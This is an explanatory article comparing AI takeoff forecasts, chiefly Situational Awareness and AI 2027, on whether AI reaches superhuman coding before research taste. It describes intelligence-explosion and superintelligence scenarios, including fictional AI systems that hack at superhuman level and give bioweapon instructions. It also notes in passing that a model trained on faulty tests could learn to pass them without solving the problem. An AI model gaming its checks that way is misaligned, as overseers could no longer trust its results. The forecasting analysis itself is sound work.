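# The order of capability milestones in AI takeoff scenarios, 2024–2026

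## What a takeoff scenario is, and how AI research divides into coding and judgment

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond humans in general. A takeoff scenario describes how that period might unfold as a sequence of dated events. The two best-known examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025). In both, AI companies automate their own research before AI overtakes people at everything else.

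AI research requires several skills, and a machine could acquire some of them well before others. Forecasters mostly sort these skills into two groups, coding and research taste. Coding covers building and running experiments. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Much of a takeoff scenario depends on the order in which AI surpasses humans at these skills and then at every other kind of cognitive work, and forecasters do not all predict the same order.

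### Scenario forecasts and probability forecasts

A scenario forecast is a story with dated events, backed by numerical estimates. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A panel beside the text gives figures for each date, and separate supplements explain the estimates of computing power, of when AI will automate coding, and of how fast AI will progress afterwards.

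A probability forecast spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief across all the possible dates of an event, including "never", instead of telling a story. The same group also publishes these forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each forecaster weights three methods of estimating when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and a model combines them into one overall forecast. The forecast is conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival after a deliberate pause would not count against it.

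Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones give people something to dispute and build on. He and his colleagues had to commit to specifics even where nobody knows the answer, such as what goals a future AI would have. He recalled giving the version in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

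Picking the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem either. In Lifland's example, each month carries a 3% chance of some drastic event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. The story as a whole will then be too calm, and Lifland thought that his team had probably erred in that direction.

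The year given for a milestone also depends on whether it is the mode or the median of the forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the modal year is the year the forecasters think most likely for a milestone, and the median arrival date is the time by which they see a 50% chance that it has happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5% chance of happening next year, 20% the year after, 15% in the third year and 10% in the fourth, and spread the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The modal year would be the second, and the median would fall at the end of the fourth.

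A scenario describes one course of events, so its writer has to choose a single year, and the most likely one is a natural choice. For the AI Futures Project that year was 2027, though its members' medians were somewhat later. The choice also reflects when the scenario was drafted. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when drafting began. Kokotajlo's median moved later before publication, but shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. Some newspapers later compared the old modal year with the output of a newer model run at median settings. As the AI Futures Project complained, this comparison mixes two different statistics and exaggerates how much the forecasters changed their minds.

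According to Lifland, the team copied its estimates of computing power almost directly into the story. The estimates of timelines and takeoff came later and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff estimates did inform how far apart the story places coding automation, full research automation and superintelligence. The spacing of these milestones is therefore a considered judgment rather than the direct result of a calculation.

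### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn mathematics better if the hard problems came late in its training. She uses research taste to pick this idea out of a dozen and to decide how small a model to test it on. She then writes the code that reorders the training data, connects it to the company's training software and looks for bugs. This work is coding, as is launching the experiment and monitoring it. The experiment may run for days, depending on the hardware. When it finishes, the model's score has gone up by two points. She needs research taste again to judge whether the gain is real or noise, whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger, and which experiment to run next.

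Researchers describe their work in similar terms. The eight participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They said that implementing a hypothesis took much longer than coming up with it, but that both were crucial.

At a company, many such loops run at once and compete for the same chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month. Most of the chips are busy with one big training run. The research teams share the rest, and each team completes about one small training run a week. In between, individual members do miniature runs to test and debug their code. If an idea works in miniature, the team tries it in a small run. The most promising ideas are then tested at a larger scale, and a few eventually go into the big training run. The chips are seldom idle, because one team's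 experiment runs while another team writes code.

The terms for these two kinds of work vary between documents. Kokotajlo and Lifland write of "experiment implementation" and "experiment selection", while the scenario itself uses "research engineering" and "research taste". The categories also differ slightly in scope. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project counts designing experiments as engineering, but Lifland told AXRP that taste includes anything that goes into choosing better experiments. Deciding which variables to hold fixed in a test therefore involves some of both.

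Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research workflow more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. (O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations.) Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it, and presents the list as a first attempt that may well have gaps. With so many tasks, it is hard to name a single day on which AI "automates coding", so forecasters who want a dated milestone have to choose a threshold, and they choose different ones.

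### The measures forecasters use

**Effective compute** is computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The measure puts hardware and algorithms on one scale, which is useful because the AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. The scale suits some advances better than others. For example, the group also counts the shift from game-playing systems to large language models as algorithmic progress, but that shift made new tasks possible as well as reducing the compute needed for old ones.

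**Experiment compute** is the computing power available for research experiments, not counting the main training runs. If a company has a million chips and uses 800,000 for training and serving customers, it has 200,000 left for experiments, no matter how many ideas its researchers have.

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, reasoning that their work needs more compute. The 40% figure is a guess based on a tiny sample, so it is less certain than the broader conclusion that a compute shortage slows research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on another set of interviews with AI researchers, also concluded that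 the time experiments take would hold progress back even if thinking were abundant. Forethought added that AI could probably get far more insight from the same compute through better experimental design and better priorities.

An AI's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if the AI finishes in five minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produces the best-known time horizon figures. It times people on a set of mostly coding tasks, or estimates the time where it has no measurement, and records how often an AI succeeds at tasks of each length. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%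 or 80%.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the method's human timings come only from people who succeeded. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person needs an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. Forecasters also disagree widely about which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. This is a larger problem, because two people can accept the same trend line and predict very different dates.

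**AI research uplift** is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with humans alone. The AI Futures Project calls it the progress multiplier. With an uplift of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. Uplift covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so a company whose programmers work ten times faster may still have an uplift well below 10.

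Uplift is also a relative speed, not a measure of how much is left to discover. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the cost of training a certain model halves every year under human research. If uplift then jumps to 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached hard limits after five to ten more halvings, AI would reach the same limits after about 18 to 37 days.

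A **software intelligence explosion** is AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate without additional chips. For example, AI might take eight months to double the efficiency of its software, four months to double it again, and two months for the next doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

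Acceleration is not guaranteed, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares how quickly the research taste of AI systems improves with how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling can take less time than the one before. Otherwise, the acceleration may fade until more chips arrive.

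### Why the order matters

If the made-up experiment takes one day to choose, four to code, four to run and one to interpret, an AI that codes instantly cuts the ten days to six. Even an unlimited speed-up in coding therefore makes research only about 1.7 times faster. That estimate is too high, because six-day cycles mean more runs each month on chips that other teams are already using. If better choices let the company reach the same discovery with half as many experiments, progress doubles on the same chips. Lifland defined research taste this way on AXRP, saying that taste that is five times better gets five times the value out of each unit of experiment compute.

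Good coders also save chip time, by catching a bug before it ruins a week-long run or by stopping a failed experiment early. But if AI passes human level at coding first, people still decide what to try, and their judgment and supply of chips determine how fast research moves. Once AI also matches them at research taste, a company can run the entire research cycle without human researchers, and each improved system can work on the next one. In takeoff scenarios, AI then surpasses humans at everything else, because the automated researchers can work on whatever skills AI still lacks.

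The order of the milestones affects how a takeoff unfolds. If AI takes over most office work before it can do research, economic upheaval comes before AI progress speeds up. If AI acquires research taste at the same time as coding ability, there would be hardly any period in which people direct teams of AI coders. That period could also last many years if taste needs some discovery that faster coding does little to speed up.

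## Situational Awareness: the AI researcher as the first milestone

Before publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The first decisive milestone in his forecast is an automated AI researcher, an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and argues in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, that it is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The job includes choosing experiments as well as coding them, so his milestone combines two skills that other forecasters date separately.

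General superintelligence comes next. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, automated researchers improve AI software until AI far surpasses people, probably within about a year. They also add any skills outside AI research that the first systems lacked, so AI can then do all cognitive work. Aschenbrenner expects robotics to follow, because he thinks its remaining problems are mostly in the algorithms. Superintelligent AI and robots then do a century of research in other sciences in a few years, and economic growth might pass 30% a year. Military superiority may come before robots, since he thinks an early superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking. Axios' summary from the month of publication, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), lists among his main claims that superintelligence will become America's most important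 national defence project.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner adds up the growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. For about fifteen years, the computing power behind leading models had grown by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, mainly because companies spent more on it. Better algorithms added about another 0.5 OOMs a year. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

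Improvements in chips and algorithms multiply, so their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. If each contributes 0.5 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold, in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess is higher, at about 5 OOMs (100,000-fold) above GPT-4 by the end of 2027.

| Growth in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years after GPT-4 at the trend rates | Aschenbrenner's forecast to the end of 2027 |
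|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The figure is higher partly because he expected companies to spend more than the trend implied. He thought a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars was very likely by the end of 2027, and one costing over $100 billion was plausible. The dates also explain some of the gap. He writes of four years, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four years and nine months before the end of 2027. At one OOM a year, that makes about 4.75 OOMs, close to his best guess.

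If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with five orders of magnitude more effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute. With four orders of magnitude more, it would take about 13 minutes.

Situational Awareness translates effective compute into abilities by comparing AI models with schoolchildren. GPT-2, from 2019, was like a preschooler. It could string together a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 was like a child in elementary school, and GPT-4 was like a smart high-school student, able to write and debug code and to beat most students in school exams. Aschenbrenner reasons that if about 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute took AI from preschool to the end of high school, another 5 should take it to the level of PhDs and top experts. He concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed".

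The size of the past jump and its effect are both uncertain. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, written after a reading group read the series in 2025, puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 21,000 times, or about 4.3 orders of magnitude. That figure is slightly below the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range and about a fiftieth of the top.

The forecast also needs a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which is Aschenbrenner's term for removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model may have to answer at once, have no tools, or lack information about the company it is working for. In METR's tests of GPT-4, the underlying model completed 5% of a set of tasks, and the version that OpenAI released completed 20%. Later training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40% with the same underlying model. Aschenbrenner thought that the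 gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as those from chips or algorithms, but he could not put them on the same scale.

Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that work like remote employees. They would learn about their employer as a new hire does, use a computer, and work for much longer on one problem. He estimated that models in 2024 could use only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning before they lost track of the problem. If people think at roughly 100 tokens a minute, as he assumed, that is equivalent to a few minutes of thinking, and millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months. A study of the board game Hex had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more thinking could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If the same were true of language models, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute.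 A result from a board game is weak evidence for language models, but companies could try longer reasoning without knowing the exact ratio.

Aschenbrenner names several ways the forecast could fail. The most serious is a shortage of training data, since the leading models had already used much of the internet and repeating the same text soon stops helping. He expected companies to find methods that learn more from each text, as a student does by working through problems instead of skimming the textbook, but he saw a real chance that they wouldn't. If they didn't, he thought AI might still be as important as the internet without reaching AGI.

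Aschenbrenner's case for AGI this decade also depends on growth in effective compute slowing down later. Companies can go from million-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar training clusters only once. If AGI needs an unknown number of orders of magnitude more effective compute, and effective compute grows unusually fast in the 2020s, then the most likely year for AGI falls in or near this decade, even for someone whose median estimate is much later.

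### Why one automated job would be enough

The extrapolation, taken literally, leads to an AI that can do nearly any job a person can do remotely. But the intelligence explosion in Situational Awareness requires only that AI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner considers the job fairly straightforward, and the whole research cycle happens on a computer, so the AI needs no robot body or biology laboratory. People at AI companies also know the job well and have a strong incentive to train models for it.

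Aschenbrenner adds that many of the field's big advances were simple ideas, such as adding a network layer's input back to its output, or fixing a mistake in earlier work on how to scale up models. This makes it easier to believe that an AI could find the next one. But an idea that is simple to describe can still be hard to pick out from thousands of equally simple ideas that don't work, and doing so takes research taste.

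Aschenbrenner points out that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, the intelligence explosion could begin before AI can design extreme biological weapons. Governments that were waiting for a smaller biological incident before acting might then get no warning.

*Situational Awareness* estimates how many automated researchers could run at once in 2027. It assumes chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia A100s, at about $1 an hour each. At 2024 prices for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of nearly 170 million people, which the essay rounds up to 200 million. Setting half the chips aside for experiments leaves about 100 million researchers.

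Every number in this estimate is rough, but the argument would hold even with large errors. If an AI needed ten times as many tokens as a person for the same thought, there would still be 10 million AI researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading company in 2024. Aschenbrenner also calculates that the AIs could run as fewer, faster copies, with about a million each thinking 100 times as fast as a person.

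Human researchers improve algorithms by 0.5 OOMs a year, or 5 OOMs in a decade. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make the same progress in a year or less, an AI research uplift of at least 10. The gain would be about as large as the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from an AI that already matched expert researchers. He considers a tenfold speed-up conservative because research effort would have grown about a millionfold.

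### The bottlenecks he considers

Aschenbrenner thinks the most important obstacle is limited compute for experiments. The automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers, and might spend most of their time waiting for results. He therefore expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. Even that speedup would require the automated researchers to use each chip about ten times as effectively.

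He thinks they could. After another five orders of magnitude of growth, even a "small" experiment could be as large as GPT-4. Every gain in efficiency would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of their compute by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. An intern at one company told him that a senior researcher kept calling the intern's proposed experiments unnecessary because he could already predict the results. An AI that had studied millions of past experiments might develop even better intuitions.

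Aschenbrenner can assume the full saving because his first milestone includes research taste. A company that had automated only coding would avoid the bugs but would still run the uninformative experiments.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that few academics worked on large language models until recently, and that those who did couldn't see the companies' unpublished methods. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had much more experiment compute than OpenAI but didn't improve its algorithms much faster. These replies raise reasonable doubts about the comparison with academics, but they don't establish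 a tenfold gain. Other forecasters dispute that figure, which is Aschenbrenner's own judgment.

Large training runs are a related problem, because each one takes months. Aschenbrenner suggests that a company could do only one or two during the intelligence explosion, after accumulating several orders of magnitude of improvements from smaller experiments. AI would then advance in a few big jumps, and people would have little chance to study the systems in between.

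The next obstacle is the part of the job that AI can't yet do. Even if AI did 70% of the work instantly, the other 30% would limit the speed-up to about 3.3 times. Aschenbrenner accepts this and suspects that the last 10% may be especially hard to automate, but expects it to delay the explosion by only a couple of years. He sketches a slower schedule:

- In 2026 or 2027, an AI that is almost an automated engineer, with blind spots in other areas, makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
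- In 2027 or 2028, AI does more than 90% of the research job and makes progress at least three times as fast.
- In 2028 or 2029, progress is at least ten times as fast and leads to superintelligence.

The slower schedule includes a coding stage, but the main forecast does not. Aschenbrenner writes that AI might code better than the best engineers while it is still weak in other areas, because coding is easier to train. By the time AI can do the whole research job, it will already be far better than humans at coding. He treats this early lead in coding as uneven progress toward his milestone, and does not define it or give a test for it. His disagreement with forecasters who put coding first is therefore mostly about whether this stage should count as a separate milestone.

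Aschenbrenner also accepts that ideas get harder to find, and he responds with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times as efficient, while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds. If the next hundredfold gain takes another tenfold increase, a few thousand researchers would be enough, and he expects 100 million automated ones. The process could even sustain itself, because a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, while the next such gain would require only ten times as many.

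This calculation leaves out the growth in hardware. At Aschenbrenner's trend rate, training compute also grew about a hundredfold over four years, and some of the algorithmic progress may have come from larger experiments. Researchers in a software explosion would have to manage without a comparable increase in hardware. Even if this stops the process from sustaining itself, he expects the sudden jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million to bring several OOMs before progress slows. He thinks 5 OOMs is physically possible but 25 is not, because 25 would mean training a GPT-4-level model with fewer than ten arithmetic operations.

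### What effective compute leaves open

Even if the trend in effective compute continues exactly, it implies at most that AI will be much more capable by 2027. It doesn't imply that AI will reach human level at AI research before other office work, or at coding before research taste. For example, two companies could each train a model with 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, but one might give its model extra practice at programming while the other concentrates on law. The two models would then reach human level at various jobs in a different order.

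Children tend to acquire many skills together, so the school-age scale makes it easy to miss how uneven a model's abilities are. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that putting people and models on one axis hides their very different mixes of strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which most high-school students can't, but it got fewer than 10% of five-digit multiplications right. Models had also invented court cases for a legal brief, which a student would be unlikely to do.

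Errors matter most in long tasks. Kannegieter warned that a research system that fabricated even a small share of its results and then built on them would soon be useless. A system that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without one, but only about a 37% chance of completing 100. A system that does well on exams may therefore not do as well on a month-long project, though it can do much better than this calculation suggests if it checks its own work.

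Two of his other points bear on the order of skills, although he used them to argue for later dates. The first was that much expertise has never been written down, and some experts could not explain what they do. He thought this especially awkward for a forecast that depends on AI doing research. The second was that Go has a clear winner, which lets an AI improve by playing against itself, while most tasks have no such result. Programmers can often test whether code works, but it may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running. Both points, neither of which concerns the amount of compute, suggest that AI will get good at coding before it develops research taste.

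The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* makes the broader objection that Aschenbrenner has quietly narrowed "general intelligence" to success on measures such as exams and programming problems. This weakens his claims about all cognitive jobs more than his argument for an intelligence explosion. If programmers concentrate on making AI better at programming, as the essay itself expects, AI might speed up its own development without being general in a fuller sense.

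Aschenbrenner's best reasons for expecting AI research to be automated first are therefore those that don't depend on the trend. The work is digital, the people who do it train the models, and their employers would profit from automating it. These reasons support AI research coming before laboratory biology or robotics. They give weaker support for the order of milestones within AI research, about which he says only that coding is easier to train.

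### The 2027 claim in late 2026

Some of the early evidence against Aschenbrenner is now out of date. In 2024, Kannegieter cited ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best AI scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% on the original version for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that AI would soon master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best model then scored about 60%. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, this took roughly 18 months, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since scored 94.3%. These results support Aschenbrenner's view that AI would quickly master exam-like tests, but they are weaker evidence about research, because every question on such a test has a known answer.

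Progress didn't come quite as Aschenbrenner described. AGI Friday called GPT-4.5, a larger base model, disappointing, but considered o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, at least as big an advance as GPT-4 was over GPT-3.5. Much of the gain had come from unhobbling, the part of his forecast which he had not measured on a scale. The reviewer wondered whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if unhobbling produced the whole jump. His date could still be right, but counting OOMs of effective compute would then have produced it partly by luck. The reviewer also called AI's use of computers for open-ended online tasks the biggest remaining gap in 2025, and doubted that AI would replace remote workers on Aschenbrenner's schedule.

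The trend in task length is more favourable to Aschenbrenner. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (September 2026 version) reports that the length of coding, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four. At the current rate, tasks would become about 13 times as long in the fifteen months from October 2026 to the end of 2027. An AI that could handle a two-day task at the start would handle one of about 27 days at the end. This would match his picture of an agent that works alone for weeks, at least in those fields and at whatever success rate the measurement uses.

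80,000 Hours considers AI further from human level than Aschenbrenner does. It extrapolates to a general digital worker in the early 2030s, several years later than his claim that AI would be able to do almost all remote work by 2027. But AI research relies on many of the skills AI is best at, so 80,000 Hours thinks AI could speed up its own development before then. It estimates that this could fit three to five years of progress into less than one, compared with Aschenbrenner's estimate of ten.

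"Situational Awareness" called a fully automated AI researcher plausible by the end of 2027. That researcher has not arrived, and measurements that AI companies published in 2026 show partial automation of their research. This is closer to the essay's slower schedule, in which a capable automated engineer with blind spots arrives in 2026 or 2027 and the full researcher takes another year or two.

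## AI 2027: why the superhuman coder comes first

Aschenbrenner treats an early lead in coding as a phase on the way to the automated researcher. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project made that phase a distinct milestone, dated it to March 2027 and published a separate forecast to support the date.

### The storyline

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2025, AI agents can make substantial changes to a company's code on their own, but they still bungle simple errands. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's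 scientists. Each human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

With thousands of copies of Agent-2 at work, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other parts of research are the bottleneck.

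The milestone table from the AI Futures Project puts the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August 2027, although the story introduces that system, Agent-4, in September. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) follows in November and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in December. Other skills arrive along the way:

| Date in the story | AI research | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is especially good at helping with research | Good at hacking; could give terrorists substantial help with a bioweapon |
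| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at research engineering | Slightly worse than the best human hackers, but works in thousands of copies |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Still weak at large-scale coordination |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | A cheaper version does remote office work and, after retraining on biological data, gives amateurs detailed bioweapon instructions |
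| August–September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman hacking |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | Better at office politics than any group of people |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

In AI 2027, ordinary jobs change more slowly than research does. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, but in October 2027, when the superhuman researcher is already running, AI does only 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Robots come later still. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, expects superintelligent AI to begin transforming the economy with humanoid robot workers and automated laboratories. He also lists AI that forecasts better than the best human forecasters among the technologies superintelligence might bring, but gives no date for it. Agent-3 already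 advises OpenBrain on strategy in mid-2027, but is not yet a superhuman strategist.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicts that people will fear AI hacking before they fear AI-assisted bioterrorism. AI was already improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The prediction is about which threat governments will have to react to first. In the story, Agent-1 could help a terrorist as early as 2025, but AI rises from fifth to second on the US administration's list of priorities only when officials see how well Agent-2 can hack.

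Aschenbrenner feared that governments waiting for a small biological incident would get no warning before the intelligence explosion. Alexander is more hopeful because he thinks hacking could provide that warning, so some regulation may already exist by the time AI can produce bioweapons.

### Why coding comes before research taste

In AI 2027, as in Aschenbrenner's account, a company's incentives explain why it automates AI research before most other work. OpenBrain is racing China and its American competitors, and its large codebases are unusually relevant training data. But OpenBrain wants good research taste as much as good code, so its incentives can't explain why taste arrives later than coding skill.

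The AI Futures Project attributes that delay to slower feedback on the choice of experiments and a shortage of examples to learn from. It judged that AI's weaknesses at research taste outweighed its advantages, such as knowledge of the literature and the ability to generate ideas with little effort.

Agent-3's training shows why quick checks matter. OpenBrain first gives a model extra time, tools and many parallel attempts, and keeps the best results. It then trains a new model to reach the same results quickly, and repeats the process with that model. For example, if a model writes 100 versions of a program and three pass every test, the next model can learn from those three. AlphaGo, the Go program, improved in a similar way. Early versions of this method worked on mathematics and code because those have answers a machine can verify. In the story, models later become good enough at judging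 subjective work for OpenBrain to use the method on other tasks.

Automated coding then helps OpenBrain teach research taste. Agent-3 can quickly build new training exercises, such as one that gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips and a research problem, then scores them on how impressive their progress is. Automated coding therefore helps bring about the next milestone, which follows five months later in the scenario.

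These are good reasons to expect coding to lead, but they don't establish by how much. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate that the first superhuman coder will have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, although their definition doesn't require it. AI's taste could therefore be only ordinary by professional standards when its coding surpasses everyone's, in which case researchers with better taste would still be useful but many of their colleagues would not.

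Automatic checks on code are also less reliable than the argument implies. The AI Futures Project predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. A model trained against such tests could learn to pass them without solving the problem. Even so, a company can repair a faulty test far more easily than it can build a quick test of research taste.

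### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive in two ways, with help from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's 2025 report on the length of tasks AI can complete. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 80% time horizon, at 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how long a superhuman coder's horizon would have to be and when AI would reach it.

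Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about the time horizon required for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought about six months would be enough on real projects, but he required 10 years on METR's tasks to allow for their limits as a test. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

AI 2027 uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the 3.5-month figure was based on only a few models. AI 2027 then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up its own development along the way.

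The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would and another 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's figures were 50% and 40%. Both gave a 10% chance of a slowdown.

If the first doubling takes *d* months, the next takes 0.9*d*, the one after that 0.81*d*, and so on. The first *n* doublings take 10*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total, which approaches 10*d* as *n* grows. With *d* at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028.

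This makes the disagreement about the required horizon almost irrelevant, as the calculation below shows. It uses 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out the other adjustments.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant 4.5 months each | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
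| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by about eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. In the second case, raising the requirement from ten years to a million adds only about seven more months.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of realistic, automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. People who worked on the tasks for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of many attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would average about 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that AI would reach this level sometime in 2026.

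An AI that does well on RE-Bench would still be far from replacing a company's programmers, so the forecasters listed what it would lack. They estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of AI progress. The medians, in months, were:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
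| Working from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

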